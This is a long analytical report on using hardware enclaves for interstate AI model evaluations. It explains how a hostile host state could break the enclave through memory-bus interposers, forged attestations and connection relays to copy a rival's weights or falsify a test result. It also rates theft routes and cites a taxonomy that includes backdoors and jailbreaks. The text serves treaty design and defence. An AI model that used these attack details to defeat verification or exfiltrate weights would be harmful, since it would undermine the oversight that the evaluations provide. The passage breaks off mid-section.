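# Copying model weights or falsifying the result: which threat from the host state should shape interstate AI evaluations

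## What an enclave evaluation is and who may host it

An enclave evaluation tests an AI model inside a protected part of a computer, called an enclave or trusted execution environment (TEE), so that the model's owner and the tester can both keep their material secret and both trust the result. Some modern processors can protect an enclave by encrypting the memory it uses and shutting out even the machine's operator. Rival states that agree to limit dangerous AI could use such tests to check on each other. But the state that hosts the machines has the best opportunity to cheat, and could try to copy the model or change the result.

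Suppose state A has a new model, and its agreement with state B forbids models that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. B wants to know whether this model can. If A runs the test alone and announces a score, B has little reason to believe it. A could send B the model, which is in practice a very large file of learned numbers called weights, but that would give the model away, because anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run it. B could send A the test questions, but A could then train the model to fail those particular questions, and would also learn what B knows about biological weapons.

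In this example, A is the model owner, a term that also covers a company under A's jurisdiction, and B is the evaluating state. The host state is whichever state physically controls the site and the machines, and it may be A, B or a third state. A false pass is a result that wrongly places the model within the agreed limit, and a false fail is one that wrongly places it over the limit.

### One evaluation, from loading to verdict

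*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) presents a protocol for such a test and a prototype of it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains more fully how each side checks the machine before trusting it. Together, they describe an evaluation that runs roughly as follows.

The software loads before the model. As each layer loads (firmware, operating system, test program), the layer below computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the code changes. The source code of everything above the chip maker's firmware is public and compiles to an identical file every time, so engineers in A and B can build it themselves and compute the expected fingerprints. Without that step, they couldn't tell which program the enclave runs, only that it runs a fixed one.

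Next the enclave generates a fresh pair of keys, a public key *pk* and a secret key *sk* that never leaves it. The chip then issues an attestation, a signed statement about which code is running in the enclave. The signature covers the fingerprints, *pk*, and a random number that the checking party has just supplied to prevent anyone from replaying an old statement. The chip signs with its attestation key, a secret derived from numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates that authenticate this key. Anyone who extracts an attestation key can forge an attestation for an enclave that does not exist, and people with physical access to the hardware have broken enclaves before.

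A and B each verify the attestation for themselves. They check that its signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate, that it contains their own random number, and that its fingerprints match the ones they computed. If any check fails, they send nothing.

If everything matches, A proceeds to key release. It uses *pk* to generate a symmetric key *k* and a wrapped copy *c* of it, encrypts the weights under *k*, and sends the encrypted weights and *c*. Only the holder of *sk* can unwrap *c*, and only the enclave holds *sk*. A cannot undo this step. Before key release, the host has at most a file it cannot read, but afterwards the weights exist in usable form inside a chip on the host's premises, protected from the host only by the enclave. B sends its questions and scoring code the same way.

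The test program now puts the questions to the model and reduces the answers to a single aggregate result, *R*. The chip signs again, binding *R* to the hashes of the weights, the test code and the questions. Each hash works as a commitment, which means that it reveals nothing about the data but makes any later change to the data detectable. B receives a signed statement that the model with the given hash scored *R* on the test identified by the other two hashes. The enclave then shuts down, and its memory is erased.

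These protections keep the operator out of the enclave, but they don't ensure that the program inside does what it is supposed to do. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that still accepts remote logins, which would let an administrator change the code after the attestation had been sent. Both parties therefore have to read the code that will run, which is a problem when the code is itself secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting a party black out portions of its code, provided that those portions call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

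In any case, nobody outside the chip maker can rebuild the processor's microcode or security firmware, so the parties have to trust the maker. On an ordinary rented machine, a dishonest operator can read the data, or run a different program and return false results. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that an enclave prevents both only as long as the operator and the chip maker do not collude. That is a mild assumption between a company and its cloud provider, but a much bigger one between the United States and China, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies and an American host state would have legal power over the firm that vouches for the chip. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers it unclear whether the security assumptions behind enclaves are acceptable for AI governance at all.

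### What the Attestable Audits prototype measured

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge ran their prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's cloud version of the technology. The audit described above is the second of their three protocols. The first, which is optional, compresses a large model inside an enclave and attests that the small version came from the large one. The third lets a user confirm that the model answering a prompt is the one that was audited. This last check matters for a treaty because a signed score for one set of weights doesn't show that A is running the same set in its data centres.

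The design assumes that attackers can tamper with the network, take snapshots of memory, roll a machine back to an earlier state or eavesdrop on side channels. It does not cover denial of service, because attestation cannot stop a host from shutting the machine down.

The test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose weights Meta has published, compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit in the enclave. The model received 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), text summaries, and ToxicChat, a set of user prompts that check for toxic output. For comparison, the compressed model also ran on ordinary processors with no enclave, and the uncompressed model ran on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models.

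| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 processor cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (tokens, or word pieces, per second) | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave costs about 2.2 times as much as an unprotected processor doing the same work, mostly because it needs a larger rented machine. It runs only about 10% slower. At the prices Schnabl and colleagues give, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. Their figure of 21.7 times is for the unprotected processor ($2.61 against $0.12). At 1.84 tokens per second, the enclave takes about 15 hours to process 100,000 tokens, compared with about eight minutes on the GPU.

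Nearly all of that gap comes from the lack of a GPU, and newer hardware narrows it. NVIDIA's H100 can run as an enclave, and NVIDIA puts the overhead below 5%, a figure Trask and colleagues repeat but did not measure. Schnabl and colleagues expected a production version on such chips to cost perhaps five times as much as normal inference. Model size is the harder problem, because the largest models need many GPUs working together, and Trask and colleagues list evaluation across a cluster of enclaves as future work.

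The accuracy row deserves more attention than the prices. The compressed model's accuracy was 7.5 percentage points lower than the full model's, partly because of the compression and partly because it had less room for context. If an agreement sets a ceiling on a dangerous capability, a model compressed to fit the enclave could falsely pass, even if nobody cheated, by scoring under the ceiling when the full model would score over it.

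The parties can repeat the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers and decide afterwards which attestation to believe. This makes the result harder to fake, since a single uncompromised enclave is enough to expose a false score, but it also makes the weights easier to steal, because they can leak from any enclave that is broken.

### Four ways to host

Published designs tend to treat the machine's location as a minor detail. In the scheme of Trask and colleagues, one party launches the enclave and pays for it, and that party's only special power is to switch the enclave off. This describes someone who rents a machine in somebody else's data centre. A host state has physical possession of the machine, including its power supply and memory modules, and as much time as it likes, so the security of the evaluation depends on which state is the host.

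| Who hosts | A's weights sit on | B's test questions sit on | Secrets in the host's building that belong to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model owner (A) | A's own machines | A's machines | The questions |
| The rival evaluating state (B) | B's machines | B's own machines | The weights |
| A third state (C) | C's machines | C's machines | Both |
| Joint custody | Machines that neither A nor B can reach alone | The same machines | Both, under shared guard |

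When A, the model owner, hosts the evaluation, copying the weights is not a threat because A already has them. B, the evaluating state, has to worry that A will learn its questions or falsify the score. When B hosts, its questions stay on its own territory, but A has to release the key to its weights to a chip in B's building, so copying becomes a threat. A also has to worry about the score, since B might prefer a false fail.

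A third state that hosts the evaluation has both sets of secrets on its machines. It may have less at stake in the verdict than A or B, but if it has its own AI programme, it would have plenty of use for the weights. It might also not stay neutral if A or B has leverage over it.

Under joint custody, A and B together guard the site where the machines are kept, for example with two sets of locks, seals and cameras, so that neither can touch the hardware without the other watching. The site is still on some state's territory. Joint custody is the least developed of the four arrangements, and no pilot has used it so far.

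### What has happened in practice

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, ran the first trial across two organisations, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The enclave was an H100 in Microsoft's Azure cloud, so neither the model owner nor the evaluator had the hardware. This was a small version of the third-state arrangement, with a company as host instead of a state. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for the secret model, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the secret test.

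The whole procedure took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, computing and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* later acknowledged that the trial used only public assets, so it did not show two organisations trusting an enclave with confidential ones.

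On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested one of Google DeepMind's smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with real secrets on both sides. AVERI, a non-profit that audits AI, used unreleased prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts on harmful content in a Singaporean context. So a government body has already tested a foreign company's model inside an enclave, which is the nearest thing so far to an interstate evaluation. However, the two countries are on good terms, and the model owner hosted the enclave in Google's own cloud.

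The technical account by Trask, Messing and colleagues lists the compromises. Some of Google's code was proprietary and too hard to replace, so nobody outside could inspect all of it, which AVERI knowingly accepted. Outsiders could not independently reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. A friendly evaluator can accept these compromises, but a rival state would learn very little from the signature, because the same company owned the model, ran the machines and certified them.

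Even a friendly state's evaluators may not get access to a model. Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute for testing before the model's September release, although it gave access to similar American organisations, according to Financial Times reporting cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

Talks between the United States and China are at a much earlier stage. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 during a round of trade consultations, according to a commerce ministry spokesman cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of that week, around Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation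 On AI* (2026) differ slightly on the timing of the next exchange, which the White House expected "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026".

The expected agenda for the November US-China talks included sharing testing methods, but not letting either side test the other's models. In early October 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, listed common risk grades, rules for reporting incidents and the inclusion of more countries as topics in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel for reporting incidents or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes'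 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the AI result concerned human involvement in major military decisions, and he did not mention testing or verification. It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. A photo caption from 24 November in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the dialogue should take up next, still listed it as scheduled for that month, and no report of a session is known. There is also no known case of rival states running an enclave evaluation under any of the four hosting arrangements.

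## Assess the hardware break that serves both goals

In 2025 researchers extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server with less than $1,000 of equipment. A host state that did the same could pose as an enclave and collect the weights, or sign a score that no enclave had computed.

### Why encrypted memory leaks

A processor has little storage, so an enclave keeps most of its data in memory modules plugged in nearby. The processor encrypts each block of data before sending it to memory and decrypts it when it returns. The data travels over exposed wiring, and anyone who can open the machine can fit a small circuit board called an interposer between a module and its slot.

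For a block of data *P* at memory address *a*, the chip computes the ciphertext *C* = E(*K*, *a*, *P*), where *K* is a key that stays inside the chip. There are no other inputs, so the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. An observer can't decrypt *C* directly but can see when a value recurs at an address, and can identify it if they already know which plaintext that ciphertext represents. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the method as building a dictionary from ciphertext to plaintext. The method works on secrets that pass through memory in small pieces with few possible values, as keys do in some common signing software.

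The chip also doesn't check whether a block is the latest version. In a replay, an interposer can record a block and later return it in place of a newer one, and the chip will decrypt the old block as usual.

Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers resisted both tricks. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that their encryption included an extra value that changed with every write, and the chip checked the data it read back. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues), Intel dropped this design because it wanted to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. AI evaluations can't simply return to the old design, because even the small Llama model in the Cambridge prototype, with 8 billion weights at 4 bits each, takes up about 4 gigabytes, roughly eight times the old limit.

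### From WireTap to TEE.fail

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, had already shown in 2020 that spying on memory traffic could reveal an enclave's pattern of memory accesses. But the equipment cost around $170,000, according to an estimate cited by Chuang and colleagues, so companies that relied on enclaves could argue that physical attacks were practical only for well-funded laboratories.

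Two attacks in the autumn of 2025 undercut that argument for servers with DDR4, the older type of memory. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, passively reads memory traffic. It cost under $1,000 and took under 45 minutes to extract a signing key for Intel's SGX enclaves, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. The WireTap team then used a forged attestation to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private programs in enclaves, and the network sent them the master secret that its members share. This is very close to key release in an AI evaluation, where a remote party also sends a secret once an attestation passes its check.

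Battering RAM costs even less, under 50 euros according to KU Leuven, where part of the team works. Its interposer behaves normally while the machine starts up and passes its checks. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it later redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, letting the attacker corrupt or replay encrypted memory. The device gets around the firmware fixes that Intel and AMD issued in response to the same team's earlier BadRAM attack.

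The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News that their attack mainly breaches confidentiality and Battering RAM mainly integrity. But WireTap can help a host falsify results as well as copy weights, because it obtains a signing key by reading memory, and a forger needs that key.

TEE.fail extends WireTap to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues disclosed it in October 2025 and presented it as a poster at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They built the interposer from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron, again for under $1,000, less than a hundredth of the earlier estimate.

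On Intel machines they extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the other attestation keys on the machine. Both of Intel's enclave technologies depend on it: SGX, which protects a single program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. The server had Intel's "UpToDate" status, the best there is, so the victim had not neglected any available patch. With this key the team could approve attestation keys of its own making and sign any report it liked. The Ritual engineer's review puts the time needed at about 15 minutes and adds that one forged report contained nonsensical fingerprints and still passed Intel's standard check at the highest level of trust. (A and B would have caught that particular report, because they compare the fingerprints with their own. They would not have caught one with the right fingerprints copied in.)

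Large models run on GPUs, and NVIDIA's protected mode relies on an enclave in the main processor, so the team didn't need to break anything further. After forging that enclave, Chuang and colleagues took an attestation with a genuine signature from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own. They then ran a chatbot interface that had no enclave protection but still passed NVIDIA's attestation.

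The result was narrower on AMD's Zen 5 processors. The team extracted signing keys from ordinary cryptographic software inside an enclave, but not the key that signs AMD's attestations, which AMD handles on a separate security processor.

That separate processor has since failed on an older generation, in an attack that needed no interposer. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, attacked AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation to support the current form of AMD's enclaves. AMD derives each chip's attestation key from a root secret, *s*₂₅₅, by repeated hashing. In simplified form, *s*ᵢ₋₁ = H(*s*ᵢ), where H is a one-way hash function. Firmware of version *v* receives a key derived from *s*ᵥ, so an attacker who breaks old firmware can compute the keys for even older versions, but not for newer ones. Shen and Qin broke old firmware through a flaw that AMD had acknowledged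 in 2021. They then found that the chip failed to protect certain permanent settings from being overwritten, and used this to recover *s*₂₅₅. With that secret, they can forge an attestation for any firmware version, including ones that AMD hasn't written yet.

The attack needs full control of the machine's software and the ability to replace its firmware, and a host state has both. The parties can refuse Milan chips, but they can't rely on a firmware update to stop the attack.

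### What the forged attestation gets the host

Suppose B is the host and has extracted an attestation key. It generates a key pair on an ordinary computer and forges an attestation that contains the expected fingerprints, A's random number and the new public key. The attestation passes all of A's checks, so A encrypts the weights with that public key, believing it belongs to an enclave. B then decrypts them with the matching secret key.

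If A hosts instead, it can write any score *R* it wants beside the correct hashes in the final statement and sign it. B then receives a false pass that looks exactly like a real one. A can also use a forged attestation to obtain B's test questions, the same way B obtained the weights.

For repairing the hardware, copying and falsifying are a single threat, because one extracted key enables both and memory that leaked nothing would prevent both. But the two goals have different requirements after the break, so it still matters which one shapes the design.

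| After the host has broken the enclave | To copy the weights | To falsify the result |
|---|---|---|
| What the other side must still do | A must release the key to its weights | B, or whoever relies on the result, must believe the score |
| What has to withstand later checks | Nothing in the score, which can be true | The score, and any recorded outputs that go with it |
| How often it has to work | Once for each model | In every evaluation where the host wants a false result |
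| What work remains | Moving the weights and running them elsewhere | Making the false score fit whatever else the parties know |

A host that copies the model doesn't have to falsify the result. Once it has the weights and B's questions, it can run the test on an unprotected machine and sign the true score. If the parties later repeat the test on other hardware, they will get the same answers and be reassured. Checks on the result can therefore miss a theft even if they would catch a false score.

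A host can also copy the weights without forging an attestation. Chuang and colleagues showed this kind of attack on Secret Network, where they could have used their stolen Intel key to impersonate an enclave but instead read the network's secret directly from a genuine one. A host could likewise run the program both sides approved, produce a valid attestation and a correct result, and read the key to the weights from memory as the program ran. If chip makers protected only the attestation key, they would prevent forged results, but the host could still copy the weights this way.

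As published, TEE.fail's attack on AMD's Zen 5 would threaten the weights, because it reads secrets inside the enclave, but it would not let the host forge the chip's signature on a result. That holds only if the chip itself signs the result, as in the protocol described earlier. If the program instead signs with a key it keeps in memory, the host can steal that key too and use it to sign a false result.

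The host state also has easier ways to falsify the result, which alter what goes into the run and leave the attestation intact. A designer who treated copying and falsifying as one threat would probably concentrate on the hardware break that serves both and overlook the methods that serve only one.

### Connections that end at the wrong machine

The host also controls the network cable into the building, and in 2026 researchers showed that this control matters even when the evaluation machine is sound. A and B usually connect to an enclave over TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. In the attested version, the enclave sends its attestation during the handshake, when the two ends set up the connection.

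An attestation identifies the software but not the server running it. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) shows that an attacker can divert an attested connection to any other server that runs the same software in an enclave. The software in an interstate evaluation would be public, so anyone could install it. If the host had broken one compatible machine in a laboratory, it could divert A's connection to that machine, and A would still see the right fingerprints and a valid signature.

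In a related flaw, CVE-2026-33697, the attestation comes from a genuine enclave, but the connection ends at an attacker's machine, which relays the attestation to the client. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) examined seven ways of tying an attestation to the connection that carries it. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a formal model of a protocol for attacks, and proved all seven insecure. One of the affected products, Cocos AI, exists specifically to run AI inside enclaves. According to CVEFeed's entry, *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks*, the attacker must first extract the temporary key that the enclave uses for the connection. This is an obstacle for a remote criminal, but much less of one for a host with an interposer, since TEE.fail extracted similar keys from an AMD enclave.

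Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake, when the attestation can cover a secret that only the two ends of that connection share. Some developers switched to this approach in September 2026. Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's implementation were still vulnerable that month, according to the researchers' own analysis.

The protocol described earlier partly avoids the relay flaw, because A encrypts the weights with the public key inside the attestation instead of relying on the connection to protect them. A machine that passes on another machine's attestation receives a file it can't open. The weights can still be diverted to a broken machine, because that machine supplies its own public key, so A has to check which chip it is dealing with.

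Diverting the connection mostly threatens the weights and the questions. It doesn't change the signed result, so B would be exposed to a false score only if it relied on the attested connection and didn't check the chip's signature.

### What the chip makers will and won't fix

Intel responded to TEE.fail by repeating that its protections do not cover such physical attacks. It listed its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and announces no plans for a fix. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* recommends releasing keys after attestation, as this kind of evaluation does, but lists physical attack as a threat its design does not protect against.

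This position is defensible for cloud computing. Amazon and Google have guards and cameras, and they would lose a lot of business if customers caught them soldering devices onto servers. But in an interstate evaluation, the guards work for the host state, the party the enclave is supposed to keep out. The chip makers have said publicly that their products aren't meant for this situation, and treaty designers should accept that.

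A reviewer who used official severity scores to decide which attacks to examine would miss TEE.fail, the attack that matters most when the host is hostile. Vendors don't count it as a vulnerability, so it has no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and no score. The relay flaw has a score of 7.5 out of 10.

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption with a microcode update, so no repair for existing chips is coming. After Battering RAM, it pointed to a feature of some Xeon processors called Total Memory Encryption – Multi-Key, according to SecurityWeek. Intel (2026) describes two modes for TDX, "logical" and "cryptographic" integrity. *Intel TDX Security and Side Channels*, a post on the Flashbots forum, explains that in cryptographic mode the chip stores a short authentication code with the data and recomputes it whenever the data is read back.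 That should catch a device that corrupts memory, but it does not stop one that only reads memory traffic, as TEE.fail's does. It also can't detect a replay unless the code covers something that changes with each write. The cryptographic mode is worth requiring, but it does more to protect the computation from tampering than to keep the weights secret.

New hardware could fix the cause by encrypting data differently on every write and checking that each block is current. Both get harder as memory grows, which, according to TechRadar, is why chip makers chose deterministic designs. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for such chips. Researchers are developing open, tamper-resistant processors, but this will probably take years, according to the Ritual engineer's review.

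### Lists of approved machines

Because they lack a hardware fix, companies that depend on enclaves have begun to ask where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues describe two such checks. One verifies that a machine is in a secure data centre, and the other accepts only individual processors known to be in safe places. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks either already had a control beyond attestation or added one.

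Sakurai's TEE Anchor shows how a list can work. Each processor has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation or in the chip maker's certificates for it. The organisation that runs the machine signs a certificate for that identifier, and the verifier checks that the two identifiers match. This adds about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines, and the tool also supports AMD and Arm. Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips, called Platform Ownership Endorsements.

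A list of permitted processors defeats the easiest form of the attack. The chip maker's certificates tie each attestation key to the processor it came from, so a key stolen from a server in a laboratory can't be used to attest for a machine on the list. The list also stops diversion to an unlisted machine. The host would have to attack one of the listed processors, which the other parties can locate and may be able to watch.

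But TEE Anchor assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the listed machines. If the host state keeps the list, its signature shows only that the machine is in the host's building, which both sides already know. If A and B keep the list together, they still need assurance that nobody opened the machine before they listed it or while it was running. On Intel hardware, a factory reset gives the platform a new identity and invalidates endorsements of the old one, so A and B could reset a machine with both sides watching before they list it, but they would then have to guard it.

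Proof of Cloud, a project supported by several blockchain companies, sends human witnesses to confirm that a provider controls specific hardware. The Ritual engineer objects in the review that this can't scale, because somebody has to verify every processor. Witnesses could easily do so under an agreement to test a few models a year on a few dozen machines. They would have to come from both A and B, and a single visit would not be enough, because an interposer attack can take 15 minutes.

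Neither a list nor a guard would stop a host from forging attestations with keys obtained from the chip maker. Sakurai notes that the chip maker knows each attestation key or the secret behind it, and the Ritual engineer, who calls the idea speculative, suggests that a government could legally compel Intel or AMD to disclose such keys. If so, an American host could forge attestations in the name of a listed machine without anyone touching it, while a Chinese host would have to open the server.

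## Assess what copying the model would take

A state that copies a rival's weights gets a finished model without having to train it. The gain depends on what the state could have used instead. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the rival's weights are worth stealing only if its model is better than the best open-weight model.

### What the weights are worth, and for how long

In early December 2026, stealing the best proprietary model would have put a thief about three months ahead of the best open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds when a proprietary model first matched each leading open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon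 Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates of the gap are longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. For cyber skills, Barry puts the gap at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably closer to the real gap.

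All these figures compare models that companies have released. An agreement might well require testing before release, and then the thief would also gain the time left until the planned release.

The lead shrinks unevenly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a gap that resets with every release cycle, so a stolen model may keep its full value for months and then lose most of it in a day. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model from China, roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

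The saving in training costs shrinks too. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored about the same on Epoch's index and took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just over 1% as many. A state that stole Grok 4 on its release day would have had about six months before a free model scored as well.

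A Chinese host would also gain more from copying than an American one. It could get an American model months ahead of the best Chinese open-weight one. An American host would get little extra capability from a Chinese model that trailed the American ones, and nothing from one already public. It might still want a private copy for intelligence purposes, for example to search for prompts that make the model misbehave inside Chinese systems.

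A state that didn't steal the weights would still have a good deal of cyber capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the fixes. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000. Theft would advance the state's capability by some months.

### What the thief still needs

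To use the weights, a thief also needs the model's architecture (how many layers it has and how they connect), code that runs the model, and computers with enough memory.

An enclave evaluation gives the host most of what it would need to copy the model. The approved test program has to include code that runs the model. That code follows the model's architecture, and both sides read it in advance. If the owner redacts some of the code, that part still has to run in the enclave, where a host that can read the weights can probably read it too.

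Getting the computers to run a copied model would be a modest obstacle for a state. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At one byte per parameter, its weights would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Serving such a model to millions of people would take far more chips, but a laboratory or an intelligence agency could do a lot with a few copies. If the host provided the machines for the evaluation, it already owns enough to run one copy.

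### Three kinds of route

| What the host obtains | How much of the model it yields | Whether a partial result is useful |
|---|---|---|
| The decryption key | All of it, exactly | Hardly ever, since half a key opens nothing |
| Data in use | Anything from fragments to all of it | Sometimes, after more training to fill the gaps |
| The model's outputs | An imitation | Yes, and it improves with more outputs |

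The host's best target is the decryption key. The encrypted weights have to enter the host's building, and the host can keep a copy of the file indefinitely. A typical key is only 256 bits (32 bytes) long. Once the host has it, whether by taking it from memory or by using a forged attestation to get the owner to send it to a fake enclave, it can decrypt its copy and have the same model as the owner.

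Data in use is harder to collect. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* quotes a vendor's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which the attacks of 2025 disproved. But those attacks work on data with few possible values. Memory encryption commonly handles 16 bytes at a time, and a block of 16 one-byte weights has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to list in a dictionary of ciphertexts. So a host with an interposer would do better to look for the key than to try to read the weights directly.

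Side channels, such as timing or power use, could leak fragments of the weights. A model passes each prompt through its layers in order, so a copy with large gaps won't work properly until somebody trains replacements for the missing parts. A few stolen layers are therefore worth far less than their share of the file. Training replacements could take far fewer resources than training a whole model, but it still requires data, computers and skill, and the result may be worse than the original.

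The remaining route is distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. In 2025 OpenAI said that DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models through large-scale automated queries. A distilled model doesn't contain the original weights and tends to be best at the kinds of task it was trained on, but even a rough copy can save a developer time.

An evaluation is a poor opportunity for distillation. The Cambridge prototype ran 1,500 prompts through its model and released only aggregate scores, which are no use for training. Even if the parties kept every answer, 1,500 answers would be a tiny training set. If the model is on sale, a rival can buy far more answers through ordinary accounts, and withholding the model from the evaluation wouldn't prevent that.

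### The RUSI taxonomy

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the fullest public classification of these risks. It comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, and draws on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts. Google supported the project. The paper distinguishes three levels of access: black-box, where an evaluator can only send prompts and see answers; grey-box, with some view of the model's internals; and white-box, with full access to weights, training data and documentation.

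Hurel and colleagues identify seven categories of risk. Model theft means acquiring a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how the model was made, such as its training methods, data pipelines and alignment techniques, to build a similar one. Model manipulation changes the model, for example by planting a backdoor, while a jailbreak or safety bypass gets around its safeguards without changing the weights. Accidental exposure needs no adversary. Credential compromise is the theft of an evaluator's login, and access persistence is access that continues after it should have ended. They add weaponisation, the use of a model to do real-world harm, as a possible outcome of the others.

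They rate a risk as high when the type of access is a primary mechanism for it, medium when the access meaningfully helps, and low when it contributes only indirectly. A dash means no rating.

| Access to | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
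| Internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
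| Tools and connected systems | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Separating theft from reconstruction is useful here because stolen weights become outdated as new models appear, whereas a good training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. An enclave evaluation puts the weights at risk but does not require the training data or training code, so the owner can keep at home the material rated high for reconstruction. The host may still learn something about the design from the weights and the code that runs them.

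The ratings need adjusting before anyone applies them to rival states. Hurel and colleagues consider evaluation companies and independent researchers whom a developer has admitted, and they explicitly exclude government regulators. They rate computing infrastructure as only a medium risk for theft and give side-channel attacks as the mechanism. A host state with an interposer and weeks alone with the server has a much more direct method, which would meet their definition of high risk.

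They also assume a friendlier setting when they recommend countermeasures against theft: enclaves, session logs, contracts that protect intellectual property, and requirements to destroy data afterwards. A company can sue an evaluator that breaks its contract, but a state that has lost its best model to a rival has no comparable court to go to. The enclave is also what the host would have attacked to steal the model.

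### Moving a trillion parameters

Larger models take longer to copy, which sometimes helps their owners. Moving the weights of a model with *N* parameters of *b* bits each over a link that carries *r* bits per second takes *t* = *Nb*/*r* seconds. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each has 8 trillion bits to move.

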